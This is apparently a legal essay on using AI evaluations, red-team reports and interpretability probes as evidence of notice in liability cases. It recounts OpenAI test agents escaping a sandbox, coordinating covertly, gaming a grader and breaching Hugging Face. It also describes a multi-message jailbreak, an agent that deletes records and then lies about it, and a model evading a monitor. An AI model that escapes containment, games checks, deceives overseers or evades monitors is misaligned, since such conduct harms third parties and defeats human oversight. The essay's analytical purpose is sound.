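If the attack came in January 2027 instead, the December report would count as notice too, because OpenAI could have read it and changed the safeguards. The report might also help OpenAI. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. A developer could argue that a hospital that ignored this advice was partly to blame.

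### Tests that understate or overstate the danger

An inaccurate test can still be good evidence if the lawyers know whether it tends to overstate or understate danger. An alarming result is especially convincing when the test tends to understate danger, but a reassuring result from that test proves little. A reassuring result is more trustworthy when the test tends to overstate danger. For example, if a model with its safeguards off fails to break into a network that no one is defending, it will probably do no better against a well-defended company.

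Weak elicitation understates danger. Testers who give the model poor tools or stop it early may record a failure where a more patient user would succeed. The agents behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion were using what OpenAI calls an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort", and the company found that some agents pursued riskier strategies as their effort increased. A test with a lower limit on reasoning effort might have missed this behaviour.

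Testing agents one at a time can also understate what they do together. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the simulated Zero Energy network, but in July, GPT-5.6 Sol agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on one of its servers and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Other agents had shared their discoveries with them, and the two targets were not equally hard. Even so, a developer would have been wrong to conclude from the repeated failures in the simulation that the model was incapable of a serious intrusion.

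Some models recognise that they are being tested, which can bias the result in either direction. The usual concern is that a model behaves better than it would in ordinary use, so the test understates its propensity to do harm. The ExploitGym agents behaved worse because they reasoned about the test and how it would be graded. Many were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag, because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this. An expert's evidence that a model "knew it was a test" therefore does not by itself show which way the result is biased.

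That grader also has a problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. ExploitGym is meant to test skill at exploiting software flaws. Most of the agents in the incident obtained the flag by cheating, so a grader that checks only the flag would credit them with a skill they had not used. Their inflated scores also would not show that they were willing to cheat, which turned out to be the more urgent danger.

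Such problems are common. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Most were academic benchmarks rather than developers' safety tests, so the figures don't carry over directly. But in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a developer relied on a proxy for something it could not measure directly, and that proxy could be wrong in either direction. Such weaknesses also give the opposing side grounds to challenge an expert's testimony under Rule 702.

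### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The best public example so far of test records that might prove foreseeability comes from the Hugging Face incident. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It then ran one of them, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, through cyber evaluations that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped the test environment, and between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

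This timeline comes from the two accounts that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another without permission and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of an internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
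| July 4–5 | Overloaded the same service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and made repairs |
| July 7–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7 and did not detect the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | An alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16 |

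The June 27 alert is probably the most damaging entry, because staff knew by then that agents in this evaluation were communicating through a channel they were not supposed to have, and they let the run continue. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant.

In its technical report, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post it writes that they "should have". A plaintiff's lawyer would quote the blog post. Neither statement is an admission of negligence, though, because OpenAI wrote both with hindsight.

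OpenAI found some of the evidence only when it went back through its records. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI also found that rates of complex cheating had been rising during one of the training runs behind the main model. The data existed before July, so a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI had constructive knowledge because a reasonable developer would have looked at it. However, OpenAI says it improved its monitoring tools for the review after learning what to look for, which weakens that argument.

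The same is true of an episode in May that involved Hugging Face itself. OpenAI found that agents in two separate pieces of training work had used other people's exposed credentials for the platform, and that some of them created a repository there on May 26. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The episode would still help a plaintiff, because it shows agents interfering with an outside company's service, not just with OpenAI's own computers. If someone at OpenAI noticed it in May, the danger to outsiders was plainly foreseeable. If OpenAI discovered it only in August, the plaintiff would have to show that ordinary monitoring should have caught it earlier.

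Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13. The public evidence about the earlier warnings therefore comes largely from OpenAI. State attorneys general had already asked about the period before July 7. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated August 4, quotes a report that in earlier tests "monitoring systems had been disconnected". It also quotes a claim from four people familiar with the company that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of test data. If true, that would support an argument that OpenAI was running more tests than it could supervise. A plaintiff's lawyer could investigate the claim, but it would be hard to use at trial as it stands because the people who made it are unnamed.

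### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. LASST argues that the attack violated California's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, and was therefore an unlawful business practice. It also relies on section 1714.46, a new California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents alone did the hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint fairly fully.

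LASST has to show that the access was knowing. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, it alleges that the agents acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST relies largely on the events in the timeline, pointing out that OpenAI ran the evaluations without its usual filters, that agents had reached the internet by May 26 and took over an internal service on June 26, and that the company restarted the evaluations two days after shutting that service down. It also quotes agents' written reasoning. One agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", and METR found that others recognised their conduct as outside the task and unethical.

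OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the Hugging Face incident "serious" and said the company had taken several steps in response, but he called the suit "completely without merit".

On the public evidence, knowledge is the weakest part of LASST's case. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anyone there knew at the time that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The earlier events show that staff knew the agents had misbehaved inside OpenAI and had sometimes reached the internet. That falls well short of knowing they would attack Hugging Face, though willful blindness might cover a decision to restart the tests without finding out what the agents had been doing.

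A negligence claim would avoid this difficulty, since constructive knowledge would be enough. The late-May sightings and the June 27 alert are good evidence that a reasonable developer would have anticipated this kind of harm. It would also matter less that the warnings never reached the July 5 leaders, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. An agent's recognition that it is hacking someone shows what a person or a monitoring program would have found by reading its reasoning, even though it does not show that any person knew. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that no such monitor was running on these evaluations.

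OpenAI would probably reply that it had fixed the weakness it knew about, and that the agents then exploited others nobody had discovered. On foreseeability, this argument mostly fails, because the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the manner need not be. If the foreseeable danger was that agents would get out and interfere with other people's systems, the particular flaw they used matters no more than the rat did in *United Novelty*. The argument is stronger on breach, since promptly fixing a known weakness is evidence of care.

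Negligence would also be harder for LASST because it would need an injury that the law recognises. LASST alleges that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public about the incident, which is at most a financial loss and would rarely support a negligence claim. It also wants a court order restricting OpenAI's conduct and no damages, while an ordinary negligence plaintiff wants compensation. Hugging Face is a more natural plaintiff because it could claim the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems, although OpenAI might call those losses purely financial too. Hugging Face has not sued, and LASST's founder told WIRED that this was why his organisation went ahead.

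Unlike the computer crime claim, a negligence claim would require proof of breach. The June 27 alert shows that on-call staff could choose whether to stop the run. It does not show how burdensome stopping would have been, or whether a careful company would have stopped it.

### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a separate suit on behalf of the people of the state against the same two OpenAI entities that LASST had sued. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about the company's safeguards.

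Much of this case reads like a negligence case, although it isn't one either. The California Attorney General says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the preceding weeks the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. "Ignored" amounts to an allegation of actual knowledge, which could matter for punitive damages in a private suit, while "missed" amounts to an allegation of only constructive knowledge.

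OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Pusateri said that other major AI companies had faced similar challenges, and called OpenAI's response to the incident "extensive and transparent" (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face*). The comparison with other companies could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because if agents at several developers were already escaping from tests before July, the danger was easier to foresee. But Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases only in the weeks after the attack, so OpenAI could say that it had no way of learning about them in time.

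The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The value of these episodes as proof of foreseeability depends on how many happened before July, how many OpenAI noticed at the time, and how many resembled an attack on someone else's computers. The California Attorney General says the company refused to provide detailed information about all of them and answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

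## Red-team reports and earlier incidents as notice

An evaluation score can show that a model is capable of something dangerous. A red-team report is usually more specific about what went wrong and who heard about it. In the hospital case, where a criminal uses a model to disable a network and a patient dies, suppose the family's lawyers obtain a report by an outside red-teaming firm. One entry contains the following:

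- **Failure:** With its public safeguards on, the model wrote working code for shutting down a hospital's backup system.
- **Input:** The tester claimed to be a contractor for the hospital and spread the request over six messages. The full conversation is attached.
- **Severity:** High.
- **Recommended fix:** Check the whole conversation for signs of an attack, not just the latest message.
- **Recipients:** The head of safeguards and the product manager, on March 3.
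- **Status:** Deferred until after launch.

Real reports are often less complete, but each of these details would help the family. The entry shows that someone got past the safeguards, which a test with them turned off can't show. The attached conversation lets an expert compare the tester's method with the criminal's. The severity rating shows that someone considered the danger serious before anyone was hurt, and the recommended fix gives the jury a precaution to consider.

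The entry is proof of notice because it includes the names and the date. If the company released the model on April 10, it had known about the weakness for five weeks. If the report arrived in March but nobody opened it, the family would probably rely on constructive knowledge, since a reasonable company reads the safety reports it pays for.

Replies to the report may be even more useful. If the product manager answered that the fix would delay the launch by two weeks, the email shows that the manager understood the problem and had a rough idea of the burden of fixing it. The family would still have to obtain the email and overcome any hearsay or privilege objection.

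### Crash tests in *Grimshaw v. Ford*

Car companies were creating this kind of record long before AI developers did. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford had crash-tested the design at about 20 miles an hour and found that the impact could puncture the fuel tank. It had also tested modified versions that did not leak.

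In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), California's Court of Appeal upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from the jury's award of $125 million. The court found enough evidence that Ford's management had gone ahead despite the test results, even though the available fixes were cheap. A former Ford engineer had testified that the company's most senior managers made the decision.

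The *Grimshaw* jury never saw the Ford memo that many people remember the case for. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, shows that the popular account of the memo, in which Ford calculated that paying for deaths would be cheaper than spending $11 a car to fix the Pinto, is mostly wrong. Ford had prepared the memo for the federal car safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks. The calculation covered the whole industry's vehicles and concerned leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Its figure of about $200,000 for a life came from the regulator.

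Schwartz's correction makes *Grimshaw* more relevant to AI developers. Few companies will have written a memo like the one in the popular story, but any developer that tests its models will have something like Ford's crash tests. The hospital family would be in a similar position to Grimshaw if they could show that senior managers knew about the March 3 finding and released the model without the fix. They would face a higher standard of proof for punitive damages, though, because California has required clear and convincing evidence since 1987.

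### The rule on similar accidents

Ford's tests closely resembled the accident. When earlier events are less similar, a judge has to decide whether the jury should hear about them, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a recent case about a partly automated car.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. He bent to look for a phone he had dropped, went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside it, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Her estate and Angulo sued for product liability, not negligence. They still wanted to prove that Tesla knew Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention, so they offered evidence of earlier crashes.

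Federal courts usually admit evidence of earlier accidents only if they were substantially similar to the one at issue, because jurors who hear about other accidents may assume that the product must be defective. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida applied this test in her *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025). She relied on decisions of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Under *Crawford v. ITW* (2020), the earlier accident must also be reasonably recent, and its value as evidence must outweigh the risk of prejudice or confusion. Under *Sorrels v. NCL* (2015), the circumstances need not be identical, and how similar they must be depends partly on what the evidence is meant to prove.

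Bloom admitted evidence of three earlier Autopilot crashes. Tesla objected that none of those drivers had been pressing the accelerator or reaching for a dropped object, as McGee had. One had been watching a film, another was asleep, and the third was distracted for an unknown reason. She held that the crashes were similar enough because all the drivers had stopped paying attention despite Tesla's monitoring system. Tesla could argue to the jury that the differences made the crashes weak evidence, but the differences did not justify excluding them.

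Bloom initially excluded 229 other accidents because the plaintiffs had supplied too few details. A week later, with the trial under way, she partly reversed herself in an *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (2025). Of the 229 accidents, 211 were frontal collisions described in a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. Bloom allowed evidence of those that predated McGee's crash, but only to show notice. The plaintiffs could also use Tesla's admissions about the other 18, without going into detail.

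Bloom reasoned that earlier accidents need not be as similar to the one in dispute when a party uses them to prove notice. An accident too different to prove a defect may still have given the company reason to investigate. In *Cooper Tire* (2009), the Tenth Circuit required a close match when a party uses other accidents to prove that a product was highly dangerous, but a looser one when they only show that the defendant was aware of a possible defect. The Fifth Circuit said much the same in *Jackson v. Firestone* (1986), and Bloom cited similar decisions from the Seventh, Ninth and D.C. Circuits.

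In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the Eleventh Circuit has never accepted this looser test. It cited *Henderson v. Ford* (2023), in which that court applied the usual standard to a manufacturer's knowledge. Tesla may be right that the Eleventh Circuit has not expressly adopted a separate test for notice. But *Sorrels* already ties the required similarity to the purpose of the evidence, so the two approaches may not differ much in practice.

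Before ruling, Bloom had asked the plaintiffs for eight kinds of information about each earlier accident. Six have close equivalents in the hospital case.

| Question about an earlier crash | Question about the red-team finding |
|---|---|
| What was the car's year and model? | Which version of the model did the tester use? |
| When did the crash happen? | When did the tester find the weakness? |
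| How did its version of Autopilot differ from McGee's? | Did the developer change the model or its safeguards before the attack? |
| Was Autopilot on? | Were the public safeguards on? |
| What type of collision was it? | What did the model help the tester do? |
| What was the alleged defect? | Why did the safeguards fail? |

The last question is probably the most important. In *Jackson*, similarity depended more on the defect than on the surrounding circumstances. By that reasoning, the hospital family could use a report in which the tester attacked a bank, if the safeguards failed because they checked only the latest message. A report on an unrelated weakness would be much less useful, even if the tester attacked a hospital.

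Bloom also noted that Tesla could send software updates to cars it had already sold, so warnings it received after McGee bought his car might still be relevant. The same applies to a model that customers use through the developer's own servers. If the red-team report arrived after release but before the attack, the developer could have added a safeguard or withdrawn the model. It would have fewer options if it had published the model for anyone to download and run.

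### Failures that experts find after many attempts

Developers can fairly object that red-teamers are not typical users. They may be specialists who spend weeks trying to make a model fail, and their reports describe the attempts that worked. A jury that reads ten alarming conversations might not realise that the model refused in ten thousand others.

Suppose a tester in the hospital case made 200 attempts and succeeded once, a rate of 0.5%. If attempts are independent, an equally skilled criminal who also made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63). The estimate is rough because one success in 200 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.01% to 2.8%. Even so, the developer cannot rely on the low rate alone, because criminals can keep trying and there may be many of them.

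How often the successful input works again also matters, because an amateur may be able to reuse an expert's input by copying and pasting it. If the tester's six messages worked in 45 of 50 repeat trials, an amateur who found them online could do almost as well as the expert. A careful red-team report would include repeat trials, and a plaintiff's lawyer should ask for the results.

Accidents are different because the user is not trying to make the model fail. In the example of the clinic whose agent deleted patients' allergy records, a red-teamer might earlier have made the agent delete files by hiding malicious instructions in a document. That finding would be weak evidence of how often the agent would delete files during ordinary work. It could still support notice if it exposed a more general weakness, such as the agent's ability to delete anything without asking for confirmation. The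 family in that example could argue that the same precaution would have prevented both deletions.

Red-teamers sometimes simulate ordinary use. For example, a tester might pose as a lonely teenager and talk to a chatbot for several hours without any special tricks. If the chatbot encourages self-harm in that conversation, the developer will struggle to argue that only an expert could have caused the result.

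Courts apply the similarity rule to experiments too. A party that presents a test as a re-creation of the accident must show that the conditions were substantially similar. Tests that only illustrate a general principle need not match as closely, but a judge may exclude them if jurors might mistake them for a re-creation. The Fifth Circuit upheld the exclusion of Ford's tests on roughly this ground in *Muth v. Ford* (2006).

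In the hospital case, this rule would mainly restrict tests that the family's expert runs after the attack. To claim that a test reproduces the attack, the expert would need to recreate something close to the original model, safeguards and inputs, and that may be impossible if the developer has since changed the model. The March 3 session does not have to reproduce the attack, because the family would use it to prove what the company knew.

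### When someone misuses the model

In the hospital case, the developer would also blame the criminal. Older decisions often favoured that defence. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline spilled from a derailed tank car into a Louisville street, and a man lit a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had started the fire deliberately.

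Courts are now more willing to hold a defendant liable for someone else's crime. Under the second Restatement of Torts, a criminal act does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that hands room keys to anyone who asks cannot avoid liability just because a burglar used one, since the risk of burglary is the reason to be careful with keys.

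Earlier incidents can determine how much a defendant must do to prevent a crime. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a woman who was raped at work sued the shopping centre for failing to provide security guards. The California Supreme Court ruled against her, reasoning that guards are expensive and that an owner will rarely have a duty to hire them unless similar violent crimes have already occurred on the property. California courts have since required less evidence of foreseeability when the precaution is cheaper.

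On that approach, the hospital family would need a very close match to argue that the developer should have cancelled the model's release, and a less close one to argue that it should have checked whole conversations for signs of an attack. The March 3 entry would be strong evidence for either argument, because the tester had already carried out the misuse that the developer would call unforeseeable. Different wording, or eight messages instead of six, would change only the manner of the harm.

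Even if the developer foresaw the crime, it could still dispute causation or duty. States differ on whether jurors can assign part of the fault to a deliberate criminal, which affects how much the developer pays because criminals often cannot pay their share.

Misuse of another company's product can also provide notice. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses *R v Chail* (2023), an English criminal case. Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion on the chatbot app Replika that he intended to kill the Queen, and the companion encouraged him. Police later caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

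*Chail* gave chatbot developers good reason to consider whether their products might encourage someone planning violence, so the case could help a later victim prove constructive knowledge. If a different company's newer model encouraged a red-team tester who described a similar plan, that conversation would be stronger evidence about that model than *Chail*. A developer's own records of a particular user's conversations are more specific still. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, rely partly on such records.

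### The verdict against Tesla

McGee was careless rather than malicious, which made it easier for the plaintiffs to argue that Tesla shared responsibility. Before trial, Tesla asked Bloom to find that McGee alone caused the crash. She refused, partly because McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). If a product leads people to rely on it too much, their reliance is part of the danger and does not necessarily break the chain of causation.

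At trial, the plaintiffs used the earlier crashes to argue that Tesla should have changed the system. One of their theories, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), was that after so many fatal crashes Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. They also cited statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as evidence that he knew drivers often ignored the company's warnings.

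The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers well enough. Stempel reports that Bloom had let that claim go to trial partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in the owner's manual on the car's touchscreen. In its post-trial motion, Tesla replied that it had given extensive warnings and that McGee knew he had to keep his eyes on the road.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* cites the case as one in which jurors rejected a company's attempt to blame the human user. That is only partly true, since they assigned two-thirds of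 the fault to McGee.

It is hard to know how much the earlier crashes influenced the award. Bloom told jurors to treat them only as evidence that Tesla knew about those accidents, not to infer that a defect had caused them. The jury also heard accusations that Tesla had hidden crash data. Tesla pointed out that the plaintiffs' main liability expert had told the press she thought jurors were punishing the company for concealing data.

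Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argued that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because a reckless customer can misuse it. Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla calculates that limit at about $128 million. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

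The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. One of the three earlier crashes that Bloom admitted as evidence had killed a driver named Banner, whose estate also sued Tesla. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to let the estate seek punitive damages, because Autopilot met industry and regulatory standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Bloom distinguished that case partly on the ground that it lacked evidence of what Tesla knew. Tesla says the evidence was essentially the same. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees with Tesla, earlier crashes could help prove liability without justifying punitive damages.

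### How a developer would use the same records

Tesla used its safety records to argue that it had been careful. According to its motion, its engineers considered during development that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. They studied Autopilot's effect on drivers and improved the warnings, and in 2016 the company introduced a "three strikes" rule that disabled Autopilot for inattentive drivers. Tesla argued that the plaintiffs had shown at most that experts disagreed about whether it did enough, and that this fell well short of gross negligence.

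AI developers can make the same argument about red-teaming. Every complex system has flaws, and a careful company looks for them and fixes the most serious ones first. A report with 140 findings may reflect a more thorough search than a report with three. If jurors treated every finding as an admission of carelessness, developers would have a reason not to look for flaws.

This defence depends on what the company did with the findings. It is convincing if the company set its severity criteria in advance, fixed the serious flaws and tested the fixes. It is much less convincing if staff lowered a rating just before launch or recorded the same flaw in three successive reports. A developer can reasonably postpone some fixes, but it should be able to show why from records made at the time, not from explanations its lawyers devised later.

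Red-teaming alone would also fall short of the standard Rane proposes. She would have courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, then let developers rebut that presumption with evidence such as independent tests on a representative sample of real uses. Red-teamers choose unusual inputs, so their findings can show that a developer searched for flaws, but not how the model behaves for most people.

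Suppose the hospital developer had fixed 129 of its 140 findings before release and postponed the other 11, including the March 3 finding. That record would help it answer a general accusation of carelessness, but it would still have to explain why it released the model with a weakness that its contractor had rated as high severity. If it had instead added the recommended check and confirmed that the six messages no longer worked, the same entry would be good evidence of care, even if the criminal later found another way through.

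## What interpretability findings can prove

A red-team report can show that a model failed and who heard about it, but it rarely explains what happened inside the model. Interpretability researchers try to explain that. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

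Suppose the clinic's agent, after deleting the patients' allergy records, had told the staff that it removed only temporary files. The dead patient's family might want to know whether the model's internal state differed between handling those records and handling disposable files, and between giving true reports and false ones. Researchers can investigate these questions in several ways, some of which give much better evidence than others.

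### Four methods

All four methods work with activations, the lists of numbers that a language model produces at each layer.

A probe, the small classifier described earlier, learns from examples that researchers have already sorted, such as the agent's true and false reports. It then scores how closely the activations from a new report resemble those from the false ones. A high score is evidence of correlation. It means that the activations contain information about falsehood, or about something that usually accompanies it, but the model may not have used that information.

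A sparse autoencoder needs no sorted examples. Researchers record a model's activations on a large amount of text and train a second network to rebuild each set of activations from a small selection of components, called features. The trained network can then list the features active on any new text. A person or another AI model names each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature that is active on allergy lists and prescriptions might be named "patient records". That name is an interpretation, and the feature's activity is again only correlated with that kind of text.

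Circuit tracing starts from one prompt and the model's response to it. Researchers replace parts of the model with an approximation built from features, then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the response. They remove the weak links, which leaves a diagram of the apparent steps from prompt to response. For the clinic's agent, the diagram might run from "free up space" through a feature for large folders to the delete command. Because the diagram describes the approximation, it is a hypothesis about causes that researchers still need to check in the real model.

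Researchers can test whether an internal feature contributed to an output by strengthening, suppressing or replacing the feature while keeping the prompt the same, then checking whether the output changes. If suppressing the "large folder" feature prevents the deletion in 90 of 100 repeat runs, while suppressing randomly chosen features prevents it in 5, that is good causal evidence that the feature contributed to the deletion. The random comparison is essential because almost any disturbance can change what a model does. Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that the feature represents what its name suggests.

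### Three uses in court

As with other tests, what an interpretability finding can prove about the developer depends largely on its date.

A finding made before release can show notice. For example, a researcher might have emailed the product team a month before the agent's release to say that the agent seemed to treat any large folder as disposable. Even a weak result can give a company reason to investigate, much as the judge in *Benavides v. Tesla* let jurors hear about less similar crashes as evidence of notice. But the finding has to point to a danger that someone could recognise. If the researcher had reported only that a numbered feature correlates with long file names, the email would not have been notice of a danger.

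A system card is a convenient source of such findings because it is public, dated and written by the company. A card might state that researchers found a feature associated with the agent recognising a test, and that suppressing this feature made unauthorised deletions more common. The family could use the card to argue that the developer knew its reassuring test scores understated the danger. The developer could cite the same passage as evidence that it had looked for the problem and disclosed it. A card that mentioned the feature but no experiment suppressing it would be weaker evidence for the family, because the feature might not have affected the agent's behaviour.

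A finding made after the accident can show how the harm arose. The family's expert, given access to the version of the model the clinic used, might run interventions on it and conclude that the agent would have deleted any large folder, whatever the clinic's instructions said. The family could use that finding to rebut a claim that the clinic was to blame, but it would not show that anyone at the company knew this in April.

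A later finding can support constructive knowledge only if the method existed and was practicable when the company released the agent. The expert would have to show that researchers had published the method by then, that it worked on models of this kind at a reasonable cost, and that it would probably have revealed the danger. Choi distinguishes commonly used techniques from cutting-edge research, and the same distinction matters here. A probe that any competent engineer could have trained in an afternoon is a stronger basis for constructive knowledge than a circuit diagram that took a specialist team six months to produce. Whether the developer had a duty to look is a separate question.

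### Probes for deceptive answers

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for answers to factual questions, including plausible but wrong answers, and trained probes to identify the deceptive arguments. The models had 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The probes did no better than guessing on the smallest. They were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% of the time on versions trained to reason step by step.

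A plaintiff could cite this work to show that developers had a way to look for deceptive answers by 2025. It would not show that a probe tested on arguments about factual questions also works on an agent's report of which files it deleted, because the two are different kinds of text. The work also found about 20 separate patterns that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger models, so an expert who presents one pattern as the place where a model represents lying has chosen it from many.

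Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Earlier probes had failed even in simple situations, sometimes flagging honest answers. The researchers measured probes by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Their best single probe for all types of deception improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results improved it by 0.108.

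That difference matters for constructive knowledge because an expert who already knows how the clinic's agent failed can choose a probe to suit that failure, while the developer had to choose one before release. However, Natarajan and colleagues found signs that a developer could get most of the larger improvement in advance if it knew what type of deception to expect. The clinic's developer could have learned this from an earlier customer complaint about false reports.

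A high AUC can also make a single alarm seem more reliable than it is. *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents that deceive under pressure, describes a probe that detects falsified work with an AUC of 0.979. When the researchers set it to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns (single steps in an agent's work), it caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. When they lowered the false alarm rate to 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

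Suppose a company applies this probe to 10,000 runs, 100 of which contain falsified work, and the probe wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. It would flag about 57 of the falsified runs and 198 of the honest ones, so only 22% of its alarms would be correct. A plaintiff whose only evidence was an alarm would fall well short of the 50% that a civil case requires. The share of correct alarms would be even lower if each run contained many turns and a false alarm on any turn flagged the whole run.

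The agents in the test were Gemini models, but the researchers took the activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts. The probe's results are therefore based on GLM's internal representation of what Gemini wrote. That could be useful for monitoring agents, but an expert shouldn't present it as evidence of what happened inside the model that caused the harm.

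The clinic's family can prove that the agent's report was false more simply, by comparing it with the server's log. A probe would help only if they wanted to show that the developer could have caught such reports automatically.

### A feature called "deception"

An expert might show the jury a chart in which a feature called "deception" becomes active just as the agent tells the clinic that it removed only temporary files. The chart does not prove that the agent meant to lie, although it would be easy to draw that conclusion.

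*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs is doing this, but an opossum that plays dead misleads by instinct. Telling the two apart requires evidence about what the deceiver believes and wants, which is hard to get for a language model.

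One example is a model trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been concealing its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. The summaries look the same either way, so researchers would have to vary the situation and see how the model's behaviour changed.

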